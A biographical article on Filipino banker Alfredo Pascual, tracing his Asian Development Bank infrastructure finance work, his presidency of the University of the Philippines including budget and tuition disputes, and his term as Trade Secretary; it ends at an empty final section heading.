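# Alfredo Pascual: development banker, University of the Philippines president and Trade Secretary

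## Training, development banking and company boards

Alfredo Pascual (born 1948) is a Filipino finance specialist who spent 19 years at the Asian Development Bank (ADB), a Manila-based bank owned by governments that finances development in Asia and the Pacific. He then headed the University of the Philippines (UP), the state-funded national university, and later the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), the ministry for trade policy, investment promotion, small business and consumer protection. He sat on the boards of large listed companies before and after his time in the cabinet. In the outline below, dates up to 2016 come from UP's *Alfredo E. Pascual CV* (2016), and most later dates come from the DTI's *About the Secretary*, his official biography as a minister.

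| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1969–1970 | Chemistry instructor, UP |
| 1972–1979 | Posts at four Manila investment houses |
| 1980–1989 | Professor of financial management, Asian Institute of Management |
| 1989–2008 | Investment officer, director and adviser, ADB |
| 2009–2010 | Alumni representative on UP's governing board |
| 2011–2017 | President of UP |
| 2018–2019 | President and chief executive, Institute of Corporate Directors |
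| 2022 | President, Management Association of the Philippines |
| June 2022–August 2024 | Secretary of Trade and Industry |
| From August 2024 | Independent director, BDO Unibank |
| From July 2025 | Independent director, Megawide Construction (he had also held a seat there before 2022) |

### Chemistry, investment banking and a professorship

Pascual graduated from UP with honours in chemistry in 1969 and taught the subject there for a year. He then completed a master's in business administration, also at UP, in 1972.

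Pascual worked at four firms in seven years, when investment banking, the business of raising money for companies through loans, shares and bonds, was still young in the Philippines. He was a project manager and assistant treasurer at Bancom Development Corporation (1972–1974), worked in corporate finance at Philippine Pacific Capital Corporation (1974–1976), and became vice-president for investment banking at First Metro Investment Corporation (1976–1977) and then vice-president for international finance at State Investment House (1978–1979). For most of that time he also lectured part-time at the Ateneo de Manila University.

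Teaching became his main job in 1980, when he took the American Express Foundation chair of financial management at the Asian Institute of Management, a business school. He held the chair until 1989, directed the school's programme in advanced bank management, and wrote a book chapter on Philippine financial markets (1984) and an article on risk in multinational companies (1988). Nearly everything he published at the ADB was also about risk and who should bear it.

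### Lending without a government's guarantee

In 2004 Pascual described the ADB's work to a symposium at a law school in Sacramento. Thirty-one countries had founded the bank in 1966, and by 2004 it had 63 members, 45 of them in Asia and the Pacific. More than 95 percent of its financing went to the public sector, mostly as loans to governments for investment projects and reform programmes. Governments had to repay these loans even if the project failed. The rest of the financing, which Pascual's division handled, went to private companies without a state guarantee. The bank would get that money back only if the business earned enough, so it had to judge the business itself.

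Pascual (2004), in *Private Sector Participation in Infrastructure*, listed what the bank could offer such companies. It could buy shares, lend directly, guarantee other lenders against political events, or cover part of a debt against all risks. In another scheme, commercial banks provided the money and bore all the risk, but the ADB acted as lender of record, which gave their loan the ADB's legal privileges, including exemption from limits on moving currency out of the country. He described the purpose as "risk mitigation to catalyze investment", meaning that private lenders would follow the bank into projects they would otherwise avoid. Pascual was an officer describing his own division, and he did not test how much of the private money would have come without the ADB.

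He had joined the bank as a senior investment officer, working in Manila and New Delhi, and rose to head of project finance and then to director. His CV does not date the individual posts, but his papers show that he was director of the private sector operations division in 2004 and an adviser on public-private partnership in 2006. As an adviser, he worked in the bank's Jakarta office. According to the Department of Trade and Industry, his projects included infrastructure, venture capital, trade finance and credit for small firms, in countries including China, India and Afghanistan.

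### How a public-private partnership divides risk

A public-private partnership is a long contract under which a private company finances, builds or runs a public service and carries part of its risk. Pascual believed such contracts should assign each risk to the partner best able to manage it. He thought private investors could deal with commercial risks but needed relief from events outside their control.

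He had seen the rule broken in the 1990s, when East Asian governments short of electricity signed "take-or-pay" contracts with private power producers. These obliged a state utility to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it took delivery, so the state bore all the demand risk. When the 1997 financial crisis cut demand, the shortage became a surplus, some governments did not honour the contracts, and most foreign developers left the region.

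Pascual drew four lessons from this. Governments should plan and regulate, and leave building and management to companies. Competition should replace guaranteed sales where possible. User fees, with subsidies from taxes if necessary, have to cover the full cost. Projects that earn local currency should borrow in local currency. But the ADB put Asia's infrastructure needs at up to $180 billion a year, of which private investors might supply 6 percent and international lenders 4 percent. Because that left nine-tenths of the sum unaccounted for, he concluded that governments might have to keep funding infrastructure as well as planning it.

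The fullest example in his writings is the North Luzon Expressway, the toll road from Manila to the northern provinces, which he described in a 2006 article for *Routes/Roads*, the magazine of PIARC, an international road association. He worked at the ADB throughout the deal, though the article does not specify his part in it.

By the early 1990s the 84-kilometre road was congested and unsafe, and the state company that ran it lacked the means to repair it. In April 1998 Manila North Tollways Corporation, a new company with mostly private owners, signed a concession with the government to rebuild and widen the road, collect the tolls, and hand everything back without charge in 2030. The project cost $371 million. Four shareholders put in $117.5 million, and lenders supplied the other $253.5 million in 13-year loans with no government guarantee. The ADB lent $45 million of its own, brought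 in another $25 million from commercial banks as lender of record, and coordinated the whole loan package. The parties signed in July 2001 after two years of negotiation, during which a Philippine president fell from power.

The contract divided construction risk between the government and the company. The government had to acquire the land, and the lenders would release no money until it had done so. The company was responsible for the building work and, after an international tender, hired Leighton, an Australian contractor that owned 16.5 percent of the company. Land acquisition ran late, but once it was complete, construction took two years from February 2003 and finished on budget.

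Unlike under the take-or-pay contracts, the company and its lenders bore the demand risk, so they would lose money if fewer cars used the road. Pascual thought the danger small because the road already carried more than 150,000 vehicles a day and had no comparable rival. Some drivers switched to other roads when the new tolls began in February 2005, but he reported that traffic gradually recovered.

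The currency problem was harder to solve, because the tolls came in pesos and the whole debt was in dollars. If the peso fell, every repayment would cost more in pesos, but income would not rise. Pascual warned against this mismatch in 2004. Under the contract, a formula adjusted the permitted toll every two years for inflation and exchange rates, but the exchange-rate adjustment counted at most half of the debt payments, so motorists would absorb part of a devaluation and the company the rest. The sponsors had first planned to raise money on the domestic and international capital markets, but the 1997 crisis prevented this.

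Political risk stayed largely with the state. The government had to compensate the company for lost revenue if it refused to apply the toll formula, and pay compensation if it cancelled the project. It also had to let the lenders step in if the company failed. An agency of the World Bank Group insured $47.5 million of the loans against political events. The government gave no financial guarantees, which a 1977 decree barred for toll roads, but taxpayers would still have to cover the promised compensation if a later administration decided that raising tolls would be too unpopular.

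The new toll risked making the road unpopular. For cars, it opened at more than nine times the level before construction began and almost four times the level after the interim increases. Pascual replied that the old toll had barely changed for decades, that the new one was in line with other Philippine toll roads, and that a study for the company's publicity campaign had found benefits greater than the extra cost. He called the road profitable about a year and a half after it opened, writing as an adviser at the bank that had led the lending.

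### The water panel and the question of who can pay

The same questions were more pressing for water, since households can't do without it. In 2002 and 2003 Pascual represented the ADB on the World Panel on Financing Global Water Infrastructure, under Michel Camdessus, a former head of the International Monetary Fund. According to the panel's report, *Financing Water for All* (Winpenny, 2003), two international water bodies and the organisers of the 2003 World Water Forum in Kyoto set up the panel late in 2001, with 20 members from politics, finance, development agencies and campaigning organisations. The report begins with governments' promises to halve, by 2015, the share of people without safe drinking water and the share without basic sanitation.

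One of its recommendations addressed the currency risk that had troubled the expressway. Suppose a water company has borrowed dollars and the local currency suddenly loses half its value. Under the panel's proposal, an international agency with an excellent credit rating would pay the foreign lenders the part of the debt service the company could no longer afford. That payment would become a long-term loan to the country's government, which would recover the money through a surcharge on water bills, spread over as many years as was politically and socially bearable. The company would survive and its lenders would be paid on time, but the government would be liable if customers did not cover the cost.

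The main objection to private finance for water is that poor people cannot afford bills high enough to repay it. Pascual answered that many of the urban poor have no connection and already pay street vendors 10 to 20 times the price of piped water. The cost of getting connected keeps them out, he argued, so any subsidy should go there. If his multiple is right (he cited no study for it), this is a strong answer for families who buy from vendors. It is much weaker for poor families who already have a tap and would just pay more. For them he offered only a general point, in his third lesson, that taxes might cover part of the cost. He also conceded that after the 1997 devaluations customers were less able to pay, even where contracts allowed companies to raise their prices.

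Pascual retired from the ADB in late 2008. Villanueva reported in *Former UP alumni regent elected new UP president* that Pascual then took on international consulting and voluntary work. His voluntary work included leading AES Watch, a coalition that monitored the country's first nationwide automated election in May 2010. UP's governing board elected him university president that December.

### Two kinds of company director

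Through his work at the ADB, Pascual also served on company boards as a nominee director, a board member put forward by an investor that has financed the company. He represented the ADB at banks, funds and manufacturers in China, India and the Philippines. His CV lists 13 past boards, nine in India and two in China, including Everbright Bank of China and Infrastructure Development Finance Company in India. It gives no dates, so the list can't be used to judge how a company fared while he was on its board.

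After leaving UP, Pascual became an independent director, a board member who has no business or family tie to a company's owners or managers and whose task is to check them. He also promoted this role in 2018 and 2019 while running the Institute of Corporate Directors, a non-profit that campaigns for better company governance. A 2019 profile from the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a state think tank that he served as a board adviser, lists him as a member of a Southeast Asian group of corporate governance experts and of the boards of four listed companies: SM Investments, Megawide Construction, Concepcion Industrial and Asiabest Group International. He became lead independent director at SM Investments.

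The Management Association of the Philippines, a professional body of business leaders, then chose him as its president for 2022. He was the 73rd since 1950, according to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies' *Pascual elected 2022 MAP president*, and he joined the cabinet about halfway through that year. His official biographies list both presidencies without describing what he argued in either role, so his views on governance are much harder to trace than his views on infrastructure.

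Pascual's resignation as secretary took effect on 2 August 2024, and on 31 August the board of BDO Unibank appointed him an independent director, according to BusinessWorld's *BDO appoints former DTI chief Pascual as independent director* (2024). BDO's chairperson, Teresita Sy, is also vice-chairperson of SM Investments, as the bank's *Governance Structure* shows. Pascual's earlier seat as an independent director of SM Investments is not a business or family tie of the kind that the definition of independence rules out, but it means that two companies with a leading director in common have both chosen him to oversee them.

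Pascual returned to the board of Megawide, a construction company, on 3 July 2025. He replaced Hilario Davide Jr., a former chief justice who was about to pass the nine-year limit for independent directors. Megawide's *Certificate on the Attendance of Directors to Board and Board Committee Meetings* (2026) shows that Pascual attended all 20 board meetings held between his election and the end of the year; every other director also had perfect attendance. He became chairman of the committee on governance, nominations and pay, which met once under him in 2025, and vice-chairman of the audit committee. Later that July he attended a half-day governance seminar at BDO. One of its three topics was artificial intelligence and its impact on business, according to the certificate in Megawide's *2025 Advanced Corporate Governance Training of Directors and Key Officers* (2026).

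Megawide's shareholders re-elected him on 8 July 2026 for another year as one of three independent directors on a board of seven, with no votes against any candidate, according to the company's *Minutes of the 2026 Annual Stockholders' Meeting* (2026). BDO Unibank also lists him as a director, but the entry gives his age as 76, so it predates his birthday in July 2025.

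## Running the University of the Philippines, 2011 to 2017

Pascual returned to UP in 2009 as president of its alumni association. The post gave him a seat on the Board of Regents, the 11-member governing body that elects UP's president for one six-year term. In December 2010 the board chose him, a retired development banker, over ten other candidates, most of them better known in academia.

### How a banker won the post

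In 2010, the student, faculty and staff regents all opposed making money from UP's property. Pascual didn't share that view, but he had voted with them on other matters. According to *News Flash* (2010), a report on the election by the campus blog Diliman Diary, he had opposed removing the elected director of UP's teaching hospital and the student regent, Charisse Bañez, and had supported tenure for a sociologist, Sarah Raymundo. The chairperson of the student council cited the votes on Bañez and Raymundo when he welcomed Pascual's election, according to de la Fuente's *Ex alumni regent Pascual new UP president*.

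Pascual had also become a public critic of the Commission on Elections. He was a convener and the spokesperson of AES Watch, whose members included election monitors, church groups, computer scientists and students. Before the automated election of May 2010, the group published a scorecard of the commission's preparations, with 20 items covering the set-up, the inner workings of the machines, training and voter education, and contingency plans. An item passed if the commission had done the work properly and on time. "Warning" meant that time was running out, "danger" that the commission had missed a deadline and had little time to recover, and "fail" that it could no longer fix the problem. *Comelec's poll automation is endangered* (AES Watch, 2010) reported no passes, 11 warnings, eight dangers and one fail as of 15 January. The scorecard measured preparations against the law and the commission's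 own calendar, so it could not show whether the machines would count correctly.

In April Pascual set out his objections, as Salamat (2010) reported in *Groups Suggest Ways to Make Automated Elections Work Credibly*. The law required a certificate, 90 days before the vote, that the system was working accurately, but the one issued in February stated only that it could work, and three of six requirements were still outstanding. He added that nobody had credibly reviewed the source code, that even small trial runs had gone wrong, and that the commission had dropped the digital signatures of the precinct officials who would transmit results. He still opposed a postponement, arguing that the commission would use the extra time to make more mistakes.

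The Carter Center, which observed the election, noted that the commission had to recall and reconfigure 76,000 memory cards a week before the vote. That bore out his complaint about testing. But the breakdown that AES Watch and its allies had called highly probable did not happen, according to GMA News' *Poll watchdog thumbs down PCOS machines for 2013 elections*. About 75 percent of people in a survey cited in NDI's *Philippines* found the results satisfactory, up from 51 percent in 2007, though public satisfaction does not show that the count was accurate.

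The regents voted by secret ballot on 3 December 2010, and Pascual won six of the 11 votes. Diliman Diary reconstructed the rest of the result from interviews. By its account, Sergio Cao, chancellor of the main campus at Diliman, and Raul Pangalangan, a former law dean, received two votes each, and the historian Maria Serena Diokno received one. Pascual's six came from the student, faculty, staff and alumni regents and two regents appointed by the country's president.

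Accounts differ on whether Pascual was still the alumni regent and voted for himself. GMA News' *Poll automation watchdog elected UP's 20th president* counted him among the voters, but also reported that Gladys Tiongco, his vice-president at the alumni association, had taken her oath as acting alumni regent on 9 September. The student newspaper, Philippine Collegian, reported that she started after his election. Romualdo's *Atty. Gladys SJ. Tiongco joins BOR anew*, UP's own account, supports the September date, and Diliman Diary names her among the six who voted for him. Pascual therefore almost certainly did not vote, but he needed Tiongco's vote for his majority, since without it he would have had five.

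Candidates were supposed to have stature in the academic profession and a national and international reputation as a scholar. An unnamed UP executive told GMA News that "many are wondering" how Pascual had met that requirement. The doubt was reasonable because, although he had taught finance for nine years, his publications were few and mostly about development lending. His case rested on the other criteria, integrity and proven administrative ability, and on the expectation that a banker could raise money.

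### State funding

UP was short of money when Pascual was elected. The government of President Benigno Aquino III had proposed cutting its budget from ₱6.9 billion in 2010 to ₱5.53 billion in 2011. UP had asked for ₱18.53 billion. (A dollar was worth roughly 45 pesos in these years.) The approved budget was slightly higher than the proposal, at ₱5.75 billion. The budget secretary, Florencio Abad, called this a rise of about 8 percent in an interview excerpted by Diliman Diary (2011). He argued that ₱1.96 billion of the 2010 budget had never really existed, because Congress had added it without finding the revenue and the previous president had vetoed it.

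The budget department also argued that UP held ₱11.9 billion in cash at the end of 2009 and that spending on universities favoured the better-off, according to Diliman Diary's *Office of the President of the Philippines gives clarifications on Budget Cuts* (2010). The department said only 17.3 percent of students at state universities came from the poorest 30 percent of households, compared with 48.6 percent of pupils in public elementary schools. The blog replied that donors had restricted the use of some of UP's cash.

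Within two years the government had changed course. The table shows UP's budget in billions of pesos, without adjustment for inflation.

| Year | Total | Operating expenses | Buildings and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.9 | – | – |
| 2011 | 5.75 | – | None |
| 2012 | 6.2 | 0.7 | None or 0.2 (accounts differ) |
| 2013 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2014 (proposed) | 8.1 | 2.1 | None |
| 2015 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
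| 2016 (proposed) | 11.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 2016 (final) | 13.1 | 2.8 | – |
| 2017 | 13.5 | – | – |

The 2012 total comes from *UP lauds 'dramatic increase' in its 2013 budget* (Aurelio, 2012). The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from *Why the government should continue increasing the UP Budget* (Saloma, 2013), in which Caesar Saloma, then chancellor at Diliman, was pressing for more money. Those for 2015 and the 2016 proposal are from *DBM eyes P2-B budget cut for UP* (Mateo, 2015). The 2017 total and the final operating figure for 2016 come from a later UP article by Lontoc, *Historical budget allotments for UP during PNoy's term*, which puts the 2012 and 2013 totals about half a billion lower than the table does.

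In his farewell speech, Pascual claimed that UP's state funding had almost tripled, from ₱5.4 billion in 2011 to ₱15.1 billion in 2016, according to UP CIDS's *Pascual reports accomplishments, thanks UP* (2017). The approved budget grew to about 2.3 times its 2011 level. The difference probably arises because his 2016 figure is closer to what UP received than to what it had planned on. The University of the Philippines' *Quarterly Report of Revenue and Other Receipts* (2023) shows that UP planned on ₱13.1 billion from the state that year and received ₱15.6 billion. Measured from 2010, before the cut, the budget grew to about 1.9 times its starting level.

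Lontoc's article also reports that operating funds grew almost fourfold, from ₱0.7 billion in 2012 to ₱2.8 billion in 2016. The calculation is correct, but it starts from an unusually low year. The government had proposed cutting operating funds by 20.6 percent for 2012, according to student council figures quoted by Diliman Diary (2011). That would put the 2011 level at about ₱0.9 billion, in which case funds roughly tripled between 2011 and 2016. Nearly two-thirds of the growth after 2012 came in 2013. Even after that increase, Diliman had ₱269 million for electricity, water, security and cleaning, which Saloma expected to cost at least ₱420 million. It covered such gaps with tuition and income from its property.

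It is hard to tell how much of the increase in UP's budget was Pascual's doing. He lobbied for it, calling money for UP "an investment in the country's human capital", and gave part of the credit to UP alumni in Aquino's cabinet. But the combined budget of all state universities rose by 82 percent between 2012 and 2015, according to figures in Open Data PH Watch's *Budget of state universities and colleges up by P5.2 billion in 2015* (2014). Nearly all of them gained, though UP's budget rose faster, by about 120 percent. UP's total also includes the Philippine General Hospital, where some ₱3 billion went on modernising equipment.

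In 2012 Pascual secured ₱1.3 billion for building projects from the Disbursement Acceleration Program, Aquino's scheme to speed up public spending. The Supreme Court held parts of the program unconstitutional in 2014. According to Manila Bulletin's *UP, 7 other universities ignore COA recommendations* (2020), auditors were still asking UP in their report for 2019 to account for or return ₱462 million in program funds, and UP refused, citing its fiscal autonomy.

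### Rent from university land

UP owns a lot of land in expensive areas, and its charter lets it keep whatever it earns, as the university's *Narrative Report on the Utilization of Income* (2026) explains. Its two best-known leases are with Ayala Land, a large property developer, and both predate Pascual's presidency. The UP-Ayala Technohub, an office park, dates from 2008. In 2010, the regents chose Ayala for the site of UP Town Center, a shopping mall on Katipunan Avenue. Pascual was president when the mall opened, and his administration had to collect the rent.

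Under the Technohub contract, the developer, Ayala, leases the land for 25 years, puts up the buildings and pays rent, and the buildings pass to UP in 2033. Whether UP got a good price depends on what one counts. The Manila Bulletin column *Despite Ayala's defense, UP still gets the short end of the stick* used audit figures to show that Ayala had paid ₱1.094 billion between 2008 and 2018, or about ₱22 per square metre a month. Ayala replied that the true figure was ₱171 (Loyola, 2020, *ALI clarifies UP Technohub lease rate*). It reached this figure by adding the ₱6 billion spent on 16 buildings to ₱4.23 billion in rent over the whole contract. But that total comes to only about ₱90 when spread over the 380,630 square metres in the column, so Ayala must also have used a smaller area. It also counted the buildings at full cost, although UP will not own them until the lease ends.

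State auditors reported that Ayala owed UP ₱209.2 million, including ₱129 million in guaranteed rent for the UP Town Center mall, according to *ALI reviews COA findings on unpaid obligations to UP* (2016). The finding was awkward for Pascual, whose claim to the presidency was his financial skill. Ayala replied that it had paid rent regularly and was reviewing the difference with UP.

The student, faculty and staff regents objected to the whole approach. They argued that the state has a duty to fund its national university, and that a university that relies on commercial income will treat education as a commodity, which poorer students can't afford. Pascual said he also opposed the commercialisation of education. He wanted to use idle land, with safeguards, and to add the proceeds to state funding without replacing it. UP's current president, Angelo Jimenez, defends the leases similarly, calling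 them "utilization of assets", as Diskurso PH (2026) reported.

The regents' fear had some basis, because the budget department had used UP's cash balance to argue for the 2011 cut. But state funding grew under Pascual while the rents came in. The rents were modest. In a 2013 interview, Pascual put the additional revenue from planned developments at ₱2.3 billion, which he called "very small" (Arcellana 2013, *Great 21st century State University*). He did not say over how many years. The Technohub had been bringing in about ₱100 million a year.

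### The late-payment rule

When he was elected, Pascual said he had "no plans" to raise tuition. The conflict over fees during his term was about when students had to pay and who qualified for a discount.

Since 1989 UP had charged students according to their families' means, in brackets from A (full fee) to E2 (no fee and a monthly allowance). In October 2012 UP Manila, the health sciences campus, issued a memorandum that ruled out late payment. Kristel Tejada, a 16-year-old first-year student there, was in bracket D. She owed ₱9,172.50 for her first semester and borrowed ₱6,377 of it from the university. She applied for a lower bracket in September, but the administration said she had not submitted the required documents. After three extensions she repaid the loan on 19 December and could apply for another, but the deadline for second-semester fees had passed about four weeks earlier. On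 23 January she appealed to pay late. UP refused and placed her on leave of absence.

Tejada died by suicide in March 2013. Press reports linked her death to the unpaid fees but qualified the link with "reportedly" or "allegedly", and it remained unproven.

At a press conference on 18 March, Pascual defended both refusals and went through the payment record, Serafica reported in *UP Manila Chancellor*. Campus officials added that they had approved 79 other appeals for late payment in November and December, and that leave was not a penalty. The dates in the officials' own account weaken the defence. A student who needed a second loan could not apply for it until she had repaid the first, and the rule made no allowance for the delay. Pascual conceded that the discount system was slow, that its indicators might not match real need, and that the poorest students' allowance was too small. He maintained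 that he had begun reviewing the discount system when he took office in 2011.

The next day he told all chancellors to allow "a reasonable amount of time" for registration and payment, which ended the rule across UP, according to GMA News' *UP lifts 'no late payment' policy following freshman's suicide*. In December the regents unanimously adopted a student alliance's proposal to let students with unpaid loans keep studying if they explained their circumstances to the dean.

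### The Socialized Tuition System

At the same meeting, on 13 December 2013, the regents approved the Socialized Tuition System, Pascual's replacement for the old discounts. Seven of the nine regents present voted for it, and the student and staff regents abstained (Rappler, 2013). The new system kept the brackets but raised most of the income limits by 30 percent, because inflation had been pushing families into higher brackets. The fees below applied at Diliman, Manila and Los Baños.

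| Bracket | Old annual family income | New annual family income | Fee per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above ₱1,000,000 | Above ₱1,300,000 | ₱1,500 |
| B | ₱500,001–1,000,000 | ₱650,001–1,300,000 | ₱1,000 |
| C | ₱250,001–500,000 | ₱325,001–650,000 | ₱600 |
| D | ₱135,001–250,000 | ₱135,001–325,000 | ₱300 |
| E1 | ₱80,001–135,000 | Unchanged | Free |
| E2 | ₱80,000 or less | Unchanged | Free, plus allowance |

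Under the new income limits alone, a family earning ₱600,000 a year moved from bracket B to bracket C. Its fee fell from ₱1,000 to ₱600 a unit, which cut the cost of an 18-unit semester from ₱18,000 to ₱10,800. A family earning ₱200,000 stayed in bracket D and gained nothing from the new limits, but the poorest students' allowance rose from ₱2,400 to ₱3,500 a month.

Students listed their household's income, appliances and property on a two-page online form, which replaced a 14-page one. UP then estimated what the household could pay, using a formula from marketing and opinion research. This is much quicker than checking documents, and possessions can reveal wealth that a family doesn't declare. But such a formula is based on what is typical of households with certain goods, so it will misjudge some families.

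When UP released the first results on 30 June 2014, students complained of this problem. Many joked online that a photograph beside an expensive car was enough to put them in bracket A. One student at Los Baños told the Inquirer (*New UP tuition scheme fails to impress students*, 2014) that his fee had gone from ₱300 to ₱1,000 a unit. He suspected that the formula had counted the earnings of a sister who worked abroad and had her own family to support. At Los Baños, 10,093 of 12,610 students had applied, and those who disagreed with their result could appeal. Neither UP nor the student regent had yet published a count of errors, so the complaints show that the formula could go wrong but not how often.

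UP expected the system to cost it about ₱300 million in lost fees and higher allowances, according to *UP's new tuition scheme to cost P300 M*. Its vice-president for public affairs, Prospero de Vera, thought the cost might be higher, because the long form had put off students who were entitled to discounts. The student regent, Krista Melgarejo, objected that nobody at a state university should have to prove they were poor. She proposed one low fee for everyone, which the board considered unfeasible.

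Congress soon went beyond her proposal. A law signed in August 2017, six months after Pascual left UP, made the state pay the fees of most undergraduates at public universities, regardless of family income. The brackets, which charged richer families more, therefore stopped determining most undergraduates' tuition three years after the new system began. The University of the Philippines now collects school fees mainly from graduate students, undergraduates who have exceeded the time limit for their degree, others who do not qualify, and those who choose to pay.

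### Research, the calendar and eUP

Pascual wanted UP to become a research university. Lontoc reports nearly ₱1 billion of UP's own money for interdisciplinary research, ₱6.2 billion for projects from other government agencies by 2016, and 41 Filipino scholars with doctorates recruited from abroad. There is less data on output. The 2016 budget law, printed in the Official Gazette's *State Universities and Colleges* (2015), gives a baseline of 813 faculty members publishing research and seven inventions patented or commercialised, with targets of 821 and eight for the year. These were small increases for a university whose budget had doubled, and without figures for 2011 it is unclear how much research had grown under him.

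He also moved the start of the academic year from June to August to match universities abroad and make exchanges easier. UP said the change and new exchange programmes had brought an influx of foreign students and staff, but gave no numbers.

The eUP project was meant to put the finances, personnel, student records and purchasing of every campus on one information system. By UP's account, internet capacity across the university rose from 140 to 5,200 megabits per second. Inquirer's *State auditors flag UP over 2012 digital project* (2024) reported that auditors were still criticising UP in December 2024 over a ₱134.6 million part of the project that dated from 2012. Chi's *State auditors flag UP for inaction over unfinished multi-million IT project* (2024) reported that UP had neither collected penalties from the contractor, a subsidiary of a large telecommunications company, nor blacklisted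 it. UP regarded the matter as closed.

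## Secretary of Trade and Industry, 2022 to 2024

The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) promotes businesses and protects consumers from unfair prices those businesses may charge. Its secretary chairs the two main agencies that register investment projects and grant them incentives. The Board of Investments (BOI) handles projects across the economy, and the Philippine Economic Zone Authority (PEZA) covers exporters in special zones.

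Ferdinand Marcos Jr., then president-elect, named Pascual trade secretary on 26 May 2022 and called him a friend, Rappler reported. According to ABS-CBN News, consumers were struggling with steep price rises, manufacturers were asking for further increases, and small firms had not recovered from two years of lockdowns. Pascual promised that supply and demand would set prices, without manipulation, but warned that prices might not fall in the government's first 100 days. One advantage for him was that Congress had recently amended three laws to let in more foreign investment.

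### Three attempts at confirmation

Cabinet appointments in the Philippines need the approval of the Commission on Appointments, a body of senators and representatives. If Congress goes into recess before the commission acts, the president has to appoint the person again, as happened twice with Pascual.

In September 2022 the commission ran out of time to act on the appointments of 14 cabinet members, and Marcos reappointed Pascual and several others on 4 October (RTVM, 2022). A dispute at PEZA caused the second delay. At a hearing on 6 December, Representative Johnny Pimentel accused Pascual of ordering that Tereso Panga replace Charito Plaza as the agency's director general. Pimentel also said that PEZA had demoted some permanent employees or left them without a position, according to GMA News' *CA panel suspends hearing on Pascual's appointment as DTI chief*. Ramos (2023) reported in *Pascual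 confirmed by CA as DTI chief after three tries* that 70 employees were transferred and demoted.

Pascual denied choosing Panga. A presidential circular had declared Plaza's post vacant and let the most senior career officer take over, and the justice department had found Panga's designation valid. According to GMA News' *Pascual orders PEZA leadership to address workers' complaints*, he also argued that staffing was a matter for PEZA's own head. His answer about Panga was good, but his answer about the staff was weaker because he chaired the agency's board. He also told the hearing that the complaints were reaching him "only now", but later said he had learned of them the night before.

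While the appointment was in doubt, the DTI published a list of his results, including ₱125.9 billion of projects that the BOI had approved in just over three months, according to Manila Bulletin's *DTI cites Pascual accomplishments since his appointment* (2022). Go Negosyo, a movement that supports entrepreneurs, also defended him. Marcos reappointed him on 16 December, and on 1 February 2023 he became the last of the president's first group of appointees to be confirmed by the commission. By then it had heard three of the four people who had challenged him. Pimentel withdrew his opposition and said that the DTI had broken no civil service rules, ABS-CBN News reported.

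### Industrial policy

Pascual wanted what he called industrialisation driven by science, technology and innovation, in which Philippine companies would move into products that are harder to make and therefore pay better. He singled out the renewable energy, digital infrastructure, food and manufacturing sectors.

The government took several steps to attract investors. In its first six months, it allowed foreigners to own renewable energy projects outright. In February 2023, Marcos created a "green lane" for projects with a high economic impact. An office at the BOI speeds up their permits from national agencies and local governments. Pascual supported a bill, known as CREATE MORE, to simplify tax refunds and cut corporate income tax from 25 to 20 percent. Crismundo (2024), in *DTI approves P2.7-T investment projects under PBBM admin*, reported that the green lane had helped 83 projects worth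 ₱2.45 trillion. Malaya's *DTI logs P2.73T investments*, published at about the same time, gave the totals as 102 projects and ₱3 trillion.

Renewable energy accounted for ₱986 billion, or 78 percent, of the ₱1.26 trillion in planned investment that the BOI approved in 2023, and offshore wind had the largest share of that. Agribusiness approvals more than quadrupled, but only to ₱29 billion. Factories need reliable power, so the energy projects could help manufacturing later, but they would not by themselves achieve the goal of Filipino companies making more advanced goods.

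The Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act, which Marcos signed on 26 February 2024, addressed that goal more directly. It is meant to raise the country's economic complexity, a measure of how many different products a country makes and exports and how few other countries can make them. Rappler reported that the Philippines ranked 33rd of 133 countries on one index of economic complexity.

The Congress of the Philippines' *Tatak Pinoy (Proudly Filipino) Act* (2024) makes the trade secretary chair of a council of nine cabinet members and four people from the private sector. The council must write a multi-year strategy covering skills, infrastructure, technology, investment and financial management, and work out how government agencies can give preference to Philippine products when they buy goods and services. The law leaves the council to choose which industries to support. It must do so through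 a consultative process based on evidence, with one list of targets for the next three years and another for six to nine years ahead.

Pascual chaired the first meeting on 3 April 2024. The programme presented there included a pilot factory and the AI research centre that the DTI launched three months later, according to the Department of Trade and Industry (2024). He said the law gave industrial policy a permanent legal basis. The strategy was due eight months after the law took effect, in late October 2024 at the earliest. Pascual set up the process for choosing industries but left before that deadline, so his successor had to see the choices through.

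### Trade agreements

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, still needed the Philippine Senate's consent when Pascual took office. He pressed senators to approve it, and they did so on 21 February 2023. The pact took effect for the Philippines that June.

The Philippines signed a free trade agreement with South Korea in September 2023, and it took effect at the end of 2024. During Pascual's term, the country also negotiated with the European Union and Canada, the Daily Tribune reported. When he resigned, the agreements with the EU and the United Arab Emirates were still pending, as was a review of the existing agreement with Japan. According to Inquirer's *Pascual leaving DTI with pipeline of investments for Marcos admin*, he hoped the next secretary would pursue all three and look for new markets in Latin America and Africa.

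### Small firms and the price of onions

Pascual made micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) a priority and wanted them to adopt digital tools, train their workers and grow. At his confirmation, Representative Jose Gay Padiernos asked how he would connect them with private financiers. According to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, Pascual replied that the Small Business Corporation, a state lender under the DTI, would provide the money. At the Asian Development Bank, by contrast, he had used public money to draw in private lenders.

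The Philippine Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the American Chamber of Commerce both praised Pascual's work for MSMEs in particular when he left, and Marcos said the country was beginning to see its benefits. None of them gave figures for loans made or firms helped, so their praise is much stronger evidence of his standing with business than of results.

At the same confirmation session, Senator Cynthia Villar urged Pascual to consider price controls on onions and to pursue abusive traders more aggressively. She cited reports that traders had paid farmers ₱25 a kilo for onions that sold in markets for ₱600, and she suspected that officials were tolerating the practice.

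Pascual doubted that price controls would work. He argued that retail prices depend mainly on what shops pay for their stock, so capping them would not address the cause of high prices. He had asked the competition authority to act against collusion among traders, and he wanted farms to sell directly to large buyers, which would cut out some middlemen.

He had a point that shopkeepers would lose money on every kilo if a price cap fell below what they had paid. But if Villar's figures were right, the price rose 24-fold between farm and market, and the cost of stock does not explain who kept the difference. Action against collusion could have addressed that markup. Direct sales would take time to arrange and offered little to people buying onions that week.

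### Pipeline, approvals and money received

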